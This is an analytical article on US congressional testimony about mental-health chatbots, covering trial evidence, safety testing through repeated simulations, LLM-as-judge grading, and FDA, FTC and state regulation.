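Taken literally, though, Torous's sentence is too strong, because chatbots sometimes fail to beat even a weak comparison group. In the first randomised trial of a mental-health chatbot, students used Woebot, a scripted chatbot, for two weeks. Their depression fell about 0.44 standard deviations more than that of students who received only written information, but their anxiety did not fall more, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*.

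A waitlist can also be the right comparison for some decisions. Jacobson estimated that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. For someone who would otherwise wait months for an appointment, it matters whether using a chatbot is better than waiting, whatever the reason. Why it is better matters much more when a company claims that its product delivers effective therapy.

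Torous wanted a digital control, in which the comparison group uses a similar product without the supposed active ingredient. He gave Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, the example of a trial in which one group talks to ChatGPT about the weather while the other gets therapy, according to Rev's transcript. He called this "middle school science". Both groups would spend time typing to a polite chatbot, so if the therapy group improved more, the most likely cause would be the content of the conversation.

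A convincing control is hard to design, because a person with depression who has been told to discuss the weather may well guess which group they are in. The choice of control also changes what a trial measures. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Comparing the two chatbots shows what the therapeutic design adds, and comparing ChatGPT with the questionnaires shows what a general-purpose chatbot can do. If ChatGPT helped people, a therapy chatbot could be useful without outperforming it.

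Woebot's makers used an even closer comparison in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, where 160 people received either a version of Woebot with generative AI or the older scripted version, without knowing which. That design isolates the effect of adding generative AI, but cannot show whether either version is better than no chatbot. The trial also lasted only two weeks.

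Torous has since co-authored *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026), a plan for a review of what comparison groups in such trials receive.

### Whether the claim still holds

Wei's testimony cited a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Zhong and colleagues (2024), which Torous did not address. It covered 18 randomised trials with 3,477 participants and found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19, which are small effects. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.26 means that a randomly chosen chatbot user would be less depressed than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if chatbots had no effect. The benefit was clearest at eight weeks and was not significant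 after three months.

The analysis of 18 trials weakens the "None" that Torous added when he spoke, but it does not refute his written claim. Pooling results from different chatbots does not replicate the result for any one of them, and a small benefit that disappears within three months is unlikely to count as a meaningful clinical improvement.

Wei also described a trial by Spytska (2025) of 104 women with anxiety in a war zone. Anxiety fell by 30–35% among those who used a supportive chatbot and by 45–50% among those who saw a human therapist. As Wei describes it, the trial had no untreated group, so nobody can tell how much the chatbot group would have improved anyway.

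Later meta-analyses found similar results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies and found that depression fell by 0.40 standard deviations more in the chatbot groups than in the comparison groups, though results varied widely between studies. For anxiety, eight studies with 1,161 participants showed almost no difference (0.03). Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits, and its structured exercises make it one of the easier therapies to put into software.

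*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a meta-analysis of studies in university students, shows most clearly why the comparison group matters. Chatbots reduced both depression and anxiety by slightly more than 0.4 standard deviations compared with groups that received little or nothing, but they showed no advantage over another program that also held a conversation. Torous would have predicted this, although only two comparisons, both of the same chatbot, had such a control. The estimate for depression ranged from a benefit of 0.58 to a disadvantage of 0.91, so both a real benefit and harm remain possible.

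Newer trials have not filled the gap. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, divided 45 students among a chatbot that taught mindfulness skills, a general-purpose chatbot and a static website. Students kept up with the mindfulness chatbot best, in 71% of the weeks measured, compared with 42% for the general-purpose one. The wording of their messages also became more positive, but that is not a clinical outcome. With about 15 students in each group, Ye and colleagues said their findings did not establish clinical efficacy.

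In a longer study, access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in pregnant women and new mothers over a year (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) appears to describe the same study. The women may not have used the chatbot regularly, and a chatbot for health questions may do less for mood than one built for therapy. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that improvements over four or eight weeks will last.

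In late November 2026, Yesil's *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* summarised a review that again found a modest fall in depressive symptoms, but the trials were too weak to show that the AI caused it. Three months earlier, VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* still described Therabot as the first generative mental-health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial.

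A year after the hearing, Torous's written claim still holds, because none of these studies shows that a single chatbot has produced a clinically meaningful improvement over a digital control more than once. But quoting the claim alone would now be misleading, because chatbots as a group seem to relieve depression slightly for a few weeks. The evidence on anxiety is mixed, and the studies show little sign of a lasting effect on either condition.

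### Testing safety by repetition

Torous didn't set as exact a standard for safety, but he described how his team tests it. When Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, asked about the team's simulations, Torous said the researchers repeat each case because a chatbot's answers vary, which means one good reply doesn't show that the chatbot will answer well consistently.

Researchers need many runs to show that a chatbot rarely gives harmful replies. If they run a prompt 3,000 times and see no harmful reply, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of getting 3,000 safe replies in a row would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit, though it is less accurate for small numbers of runs. Ten safe replies in a row rule out only rates above about 26%, compared with the 30% the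 approximation gives. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million safe replies in a row.

The Therabot trial suggests that failure rates of about this size are realistic. Its 106 users sent an average of 260 messages each, about 27,600 in total, and staff corrected 13 replies. If each message received one reply, that is roughly one correction per 2,100 replies. At that rate, 3,000 tests would have about a one-in-four chance of showing no failures.

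The calculation, however, assumes that the model stays the same and that each run is independent. It also applies only to the prompt that researchers tested. A million safe answers to a direct statement about suicide don't show how the model would answer an indirect question or behave in a long conversation, where guardrails can weaken. Researchers would often learn more from running a thousand varied cases a thousand times each than from running one case a million times.

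Torous cited a preprint from his group, which Kalinich and colleagues posted eight days before the hearing. It proposes simulation as a practical framework for assessing the risks of language models in health care. Simulation lets researchers study dangerous conversations without exposing patients to them. It can also find failures that clinical trials are too small to detect. Even if none of the 106 people in a trial group suffered a particular serious harm, that would rule out only rates above about 2.8%.

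### Who should grade the replies

Someone then has to decide which replies are harmful. Torous told Weber that about 20 researchers and volunteers read and categorise them, and that this takes a long time. At 30 seconds per reply, a million replies would take more than 8,000 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work for all 20 people, so reading everything that millions of runs produce would be impractical.

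Many researchers therefore use "LLM-as-judge", in which one language model grades the replies of another. Torous called this "a little bit ironic", and Weber compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse. Torous said that a human should at least check the grades.

Both models may miss the same warning signs. If neither connects a lost job and a question about tall bridges with suicide, the grader will pass the reply that names the bridges. More runs don't help, because the grader will make the same mistake every time. In the illustration above, 3,000 replies without a recorded failure would then be no evidence that the chatbot avoids that kind of harm.

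Human graders are imperfect too. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI disagreed with one another in roughly a quarter of cases, so a model that disagrees with a clinician that often may be grading about as well as another clinician would. But a grader can agree with clinicians on average and still miss the most important errors. If only one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a grader that passes every reply will be right 99.9% of the time but miss all the harmful ones.

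A sensible compromise is to have a model do most of the grading and clinicians read a random sample of the replies it passed. If they read 3,000 and found none harmful, they could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1 in 1,000 of the passed replies was harmful. This would meet Torous's demand for a human check without anyone having to read a million replies.

Researchers can also use machines to play the patients. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) used artificial users and clinical experts to examine how well a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o delivered a structured treatment for depression. Artificial users can quickly produce many complete conversations, including long ones, but they may be more articulate and cooperative than a depressed teenager. They also can't get better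 or worse, so a chatbot that handles them all well would still need a trial with real patients.

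## The federal oversight Torous proposed and what followed

### How a chatbot avoids the rules for medical devices

Whether the FDA treats software as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines a digital mental-health device as a product intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. An anxiety disorder is a psychiatric condition, but everyday stress is not. A company that advertises a chatbot as a treatment for anxiety therefore comes under the device rules, while a company that advertises the same chatbot for "stress" can present it as a wellness product, even if the conversations are identical.

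Torous wrote that some companies choose their words to stay just on the wellness side of this line, promising help with "mood" rather than depression. Their terms state that they provide no medical or psychiatric services. One patient showed him a chatbot's disclaimer that had users agree to ignore any medical advice it might give. He also cited news coverage of Lyra, a company that had launched a "clinical-grade" chatbot but maintained that the chatbot fell outside the FDA's scope.

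Torous asked for clarity about which tools need clearance, but did not tell Congress where to draw the line between wellness and treatment. He and colleagues at Stanford and Google DeepMind had written a proposal for a stricter approval pathway, which the journal *World Psychiatry* was about to publish.

Companies have a case for keeping the current line between wellness and medical products. Twelve days before the hearing, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that included Torous, met to discuss generative AI in mental health. Torous asked Derrick Hull of Slingshot AI how the company separates wellness from medical use in Ash, its app for support with stress and relationships. Hull said users see repeated notices that Ash cannot diagnose them and that they must combine it with professional care, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC)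 Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). He also argued that existing FDA policy already addresses the main risks of these products.

Diana Zuckerman, who heads the research group NCHR, told the same meeting that the two categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. This is a serious problem for Hull's position, because a suicidal person can still use the app even if it carries a notice about its purpose.

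Moving the line would still leave out most of the people Torous was worried about. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a treatment, so even a strictly applied rule based on marketing claims would not cover it. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, excluded widely available generative AI tools from the discussion at the start. Sneha Dave of the patient group Generation Patient asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices because young people use them for mental-health support. That would require the FDA to judge a product by how people use it, a much bigger change than Torous asked for.

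### Band-Aids, contact lenses and the case for new powers

DeGette asked Torous what extra authority the FDA might need. He explained that the agency sorts devices by risk, with Band-Aids in class one and contact lenses in class two. Class three is for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers. Torous said that rules written for pacemakers and contact lenses do not suit "a conversational interactive tool". A contact lens stays the same after the FDA reviews it, but a developer can change a chatbot's underlying model at any time. He therefore wanted the FDA to regulate a chatbot throughout its life, and said the agency would need new powers from Congress to do so.

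Torous modelled his proposal on the FDA's Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) programme. The FDA would have assessed the company as well as the product, looking for developers with a strong record on quality who would keep monitoring their software after release. According to Rev's transcript, Torous said the programme ended "I think in 2021", but the FDA's *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* records that the pilot ran from 2017 to September 2022. He was right about why it ended. The FDA concluded that fast-changing technologies could benefit from a new approach to regulation, but that this would require legislation. MedTech Dive reported that the agency had found the programme impractical under its existing authority.

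Pre-Cert is an awkward model for someone who thinks companies are evading the rules, because it relies on the FDA being able to identify trustworthy developers. The agency already has some ways to follow a product over time. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out future updates to an algorithm, and the FDA has drafted guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up with products that change constantly. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author of the Therabot trial, suggested that developers do the continuous testing and the FDA audit how they do it. That would require fewer FDA staff, but would again leave the companies checking themselves.

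Two of Torous's answers at the hearing seem to contradict each other. He told Guthrie that, as far as he had seen, no mental-health chatbot claimed to be a medical device. Later he told DeGette that "a lot of these chatbots are going through as a class two medical device".

Torous's first answer fits the record better. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, told the November meeting that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental-health condition. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) had also told members that no chatbot had FDA approval to diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder. The FDA has authorised some digital therapies that do not use AI, for use alongside ordinary care. These must meet "special controls", the additional requirements for class two devices, including well-controlled clinical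 trials. Torous may have been thinking of these older products, or of the class he expected therapy chatbots to be placed in. Anyone who took his second answer literally would wrongly think that the FDA had already reviewed many of the chatbots people were using.

### What the advisory committee recommended

The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical therapy app, built on a large language model, that a doctor would prescribe to an adult with major depression who had refused ordinary therapy. Members thought it could bring treatment to people sooner, especially in rural areas. They also listed ways it could fail, such as missing signs of danger, inventing advice or getting worse after an update.

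Like Torous, members wanted trials with better comparison groups than a waitlist. They recommended measuring patients' daily functioning as well as their symptoms, and counting how often the app misses an emergency. Once the app is on sale, they said, its maker should look for declining performance and overuse, and patients and clinicians should have a clear way to report harm. They also wanted the label to disclose that the therapist is not human, how the company uses patients' data and what evidence supports the app.

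The FDA then made the hypothetical product progressively more independent. The committee would consider sales without a prescription only for people with a confirmed diagnosis and mild depression. It saw much more danger in an app that diagnosed depression by itself, and the most danger in an app that diagnosed and treated several conditions. For children and adolescents, members wanted large paediatric trials and continuous supervision by a clinician. They also asked for precise definitions separating therapy from wellness, which would address Torous's complaint about marketing.

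Jacobson, however, warned the committee against approving chatbots only on prescription or for one diagnosis at a time, because patients often have several conditions and millions already use unregulated models. Strict rules could backfire if they kept carefully tested chatbots off the market while people kept confiding in ChatGPT. The committee's recommendations do not bind the FDA.

### What the FDA has done since

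In December 2025, the FDA cleared its first patient-facing language model, in an app called UpDoc that talks patients with diabetes through changes to their insulin, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The language model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, following a plan set by the patient's doctor. This division would be hard to copy in a therapy chatbot because the conversation is the treatment.

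On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices and asked for comments. The agency proposed judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It described three kinds of evidence, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an article by a regulatory consultancy:

- benchmark tests, possibly with simulated patients;
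- confirmation in realistic clinical conditions, which might require a trial;
- monitoring after the product goes on sale.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This is close to the lifelong regulation that Torous proposed, but a discussion paper creates no new duties for companies.

Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and device makers sent in hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported the two-part test of risk in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asked the FDA not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the legal definition. If the FDA agrees, companies could still avoid the new framework by promising only wellness benefits. Law360's *FDA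 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that legal experts question the agency's authority over software that can do a doctor's job.

By late August, Limbic was selling Unpacked, an AI therapy for depression, in the US with the FDA's knowledge but without its authorisation. Unpacked is sold through an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected companies collect much of their evidence after launch and use it to apply for authorisation later. Medicare patients phone a voice agent for scheduled 20-minute sessions. Limbic's clinicians supervise every patient, receive safety alerts and can take over. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or an eating disorder.

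Limbic's main published evidence is a *Nature Medicine* study of 227 volunteers. Each had one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's system, which screens messages and checks replies. Clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which of the three had conducted each session. Limbic's system averaged 4.5 on a scale of therapists' competence, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary models, and also scored higher than the human therapists. The study is a fair test of how well an AI can conduct a session, but it does not refute Torous's claim about clinical outcomes because it did not measure whether anyone's depression improved.

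Limbic's component tests also show why human supervision matters. The detector for suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse scored 0.69 on F1, which combines the share of risky messages a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If those two shares were equal, the detector would miss about three risky messages in ten. Limbic has other safeguards, but a product with this detector and no clinicians would be much more dangerous.

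Torous wanted both stronger evidence and regulation over a product's whole life. TEMPO shows how these goals can conflict, because regulators can use later monitoring as a reason to demand less evidence at the start. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on whether Limbic compares its patients with similar people who did not use the service.

The FDA's list of 1,614 AI-enabled devices in September 2026 included no generative AI product for a mental-health condition, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), published on an app maker's website. That July, the FDA had cleared Motivista, a prescription app for some symptoms of schizophrenia, but the app is not conversational AI.

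### Deceptive claims and consent to training

The FTC can act where the FDA's device rules do not apply, because its power to stop unfair or deceptive practices covers wellness products. Torous praised its work against privacy violations by mental-health apps and wanted it to do the same for AI. King cited three earlier cases. The FTC barred the online therapy company BetterHelp from sharing sensitive health data for advertising and required it to pay $7.8 million. The agency also acted against GoodRx, which shared health information, and Flo Health, a fertility app that passed data to Facebook and Google.

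ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group for app developers, argued in a letter to the committee that this power already covers chatbots, for example when companies make misleading claims about safety or falsely suggest that a product can provide therapy. ACT wanted Congress to see how far existing law goes before adding new rules. Relying on existing law is reasonable for outright deception, such as a chatbot that claims a therapist's licence. It works less well for the wording Torous described, because "reduces stress" may be true. The FTC also usually acts after a company has misled people, whereas premarket review can keep a product from reaching them.

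Joyce hoped the FTC's inquiry into seven chatbot companies would show how to make the products safer for children. The companies' answers could supply some of the information Torous said researchers lacked, but the FTC would have to take separate action to make a company change its product.

On privacy, Torous wanted people to give explicit, informed consent before a company trains AI on their mental-health data. King's demands went further:

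- Companies should not enrol any user in training by default, whatever the conversation is about.
- They should remove personal details from chats before training, and by default leave out whole conversations about health.
- They should publish detailed information about where their training data comes from.
- They should respond when people ask them to delete personal information from it.

The biggest difference is that Torous would let a company use a conversation once the user agrees, whereas King would have the company remove health conversations by default even then. King's approach protects people who click "yes" without understanding the consequences, but it could also deprive developers of examples they might use to improve replies to people in distress. Both approaches require a company to recognise sensitive conversations, which is difficult when a user starts by asking for help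 with homework and later confesses despair.

Consent is also hard to withdraw. Wei questioned whether a company can delete information after training a model on it. King thought removing personal data from huge training sets would be difficult and expensive, though possible in theory. People therefore need a clear choice before training starts.

Torous suggested a website to help people choose a chatbot. For five years his team had run a similar free site for mental-health apps, MindApps.org, where researchers read and summarise the apps' privacy policies. He said a chatbot version would be much harder to build but would not need a new law. Users could learn from it what a company claims to do with their data, but not whether the company does what it claims.

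### Research money, company data and MindBench.ai

Torous asked Congress to support fast, neutral research at the NIH, especially its mental-health institute, the NIMH. He wanted studies that follow children over several years to begin immediately, so that researchers would not have to catch up later as they had with social media. Pallone asked whether cuts to NIH funding had made such work harder. Torous said they had, and that he had seen colleagues lose interest in research careers. He did not specify in his written statement how much money was needed.

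Schrier pointed out that NIH research would take a while and that the public was already in the middle of the experiment. Companies may replace a chatbot several times before a five-year study of it ends. Patricia Areán, a former NIMH division director, suggested to the FDA's committee that researchers combine the usual stages of testing and that funders release money in phases, so that promising tools can advance quickly. Long studies would still be useful for questions that will matter after the models change, such as whether children who confide in chatbots make fewer friends.

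Torous wanted Congress to create secure ways for companies to share data with regulators and researchers. Research money would not give scientists access to the chatbot conversations that companies hold. He credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with beginning to support research or reporting on mental health. ACT also favoured secure data sharing, but did not want transparency rules to force companies to reveal trade secrets.

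Sharing real conversations creates a privacy problem that Torous did not address. He demanded explicit consent before companies use mental-health data for training, but did not say whether researchers would need consent too. Two speakers from MIT told the FDA's committee that companies should provide an interface through which independent researchers could test a chatbot with invented patients. That would protect users' privacy, but researchers would still need company data to learn what happened to real users.

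Torous also told Pallone that Congress could easily order the NIH or the FDA to develop basic public benchmarks, which would let anyone run a chatbot through the same tests. His team was already building similar tests with the National Alliance on Mental Illness. Their platform, MindBench.ai, is meant to help people compare language models and the mental-health tools built on them, much as MindApps.org does for apps. Torous told Clegg that the team would visit patient groups around the country, ask what they hoped for and feared, and turn the answers into tests. The first tests would cover chatbots designed for mental health.

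Asking patients is a good way to find problems that engineers overlook, such as advice that is safe but useless. The project's weakness, which all public tests share, is that a developer can train a model to pass them without making it safer in other conversations. Clegg reported that the team planned to keep changing its tests, which should help.

If Congress ordered federal benchmarks, MindBench.ai would be a natural candidate or model, which gives Torous a direct stake in this proposal. He told members about the project in both versions of his statement, but his stake is still a good reason for any federal agency to compare MindBench.ai with other tests before adopting it.

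### State laws and the dispute over preemption

Torous said a "patchwork" of state rules on AI and mental health limits what regulators can achieve. His source was his team's review of legislation in all fifty states, which Shumate and colleagues had published in *JMIR Mental Health*, the journal Torous edits, less than three weeks before the hearing.

Congress could address his complaint by overriding state laws with a national one, setting a national minimum that states may exceed, or helping states to coordinate. Torous did not choose among these options in his written statement. He also takes no side on preemption in Rev's transcript, although the recording missed the start of Pallone's questions to him.

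Democrats on the committee opposed blocking state AI laws. Pallone (2025), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, recalled that Republicans had tried earlier that year to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. He saw no reason to block state laws when Congress had not passed a similar one. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts accused Republican leaders of discussing the dangers of chatbots in public while trying in private to put a moratorium into the annual defence bill. *US Democrats criticize attempts to block state AI laws* (Miller, 2025) focused on these criticisms.

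Lizzie Fletcher, a Texas Democrat, agreed that a federal framework would be better than a patchwork of state laws, but did not want to suspend them while Congress failed to produce a federal one. King asked that any federal privacy law leave California's protections in place. One of California's new laws, SB 243, requires companies that run companion chatbots to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. King saw this as a possible national model but wanted Congress to go further and set standard categories for reporting harm that include users' own accounts.

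Like Torous, ACT described state rules as a patchwork, and it used the term to argue for preemption. In its letter, ACT warned that small developers cannot afford to follow fifty sets of rules and asked Congress to override conflicting state requirements with a national standard, which state attorneys general would enforce. ACT was worried about what the patchwork costs companies, whereas Torous was worried that it makes regulation less effective. A weak national standard could lower those costs while making regulation even less effective.

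Some members had already introduced narrower bills or were drafting them. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, and Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced the AWARE Act before Torous testified. It would direct the FTC to produce guidance for parents, teachers and children on recognising unsafe chatbots and protecting their privacy. The guidance would resemble the neutral teaching materials Torous suggested, but the bill would not change the FDA's powers, fund the NIH or give researchers access to company data. Houchin was also preparing a bill to require clear disclosure that a user is talking to a chatbot. Mullin was working on one to stop developers from implying that their chatbots hold a medical, legal or financial licence. Such a ban could apply even to a chatbot sold only for wellness.
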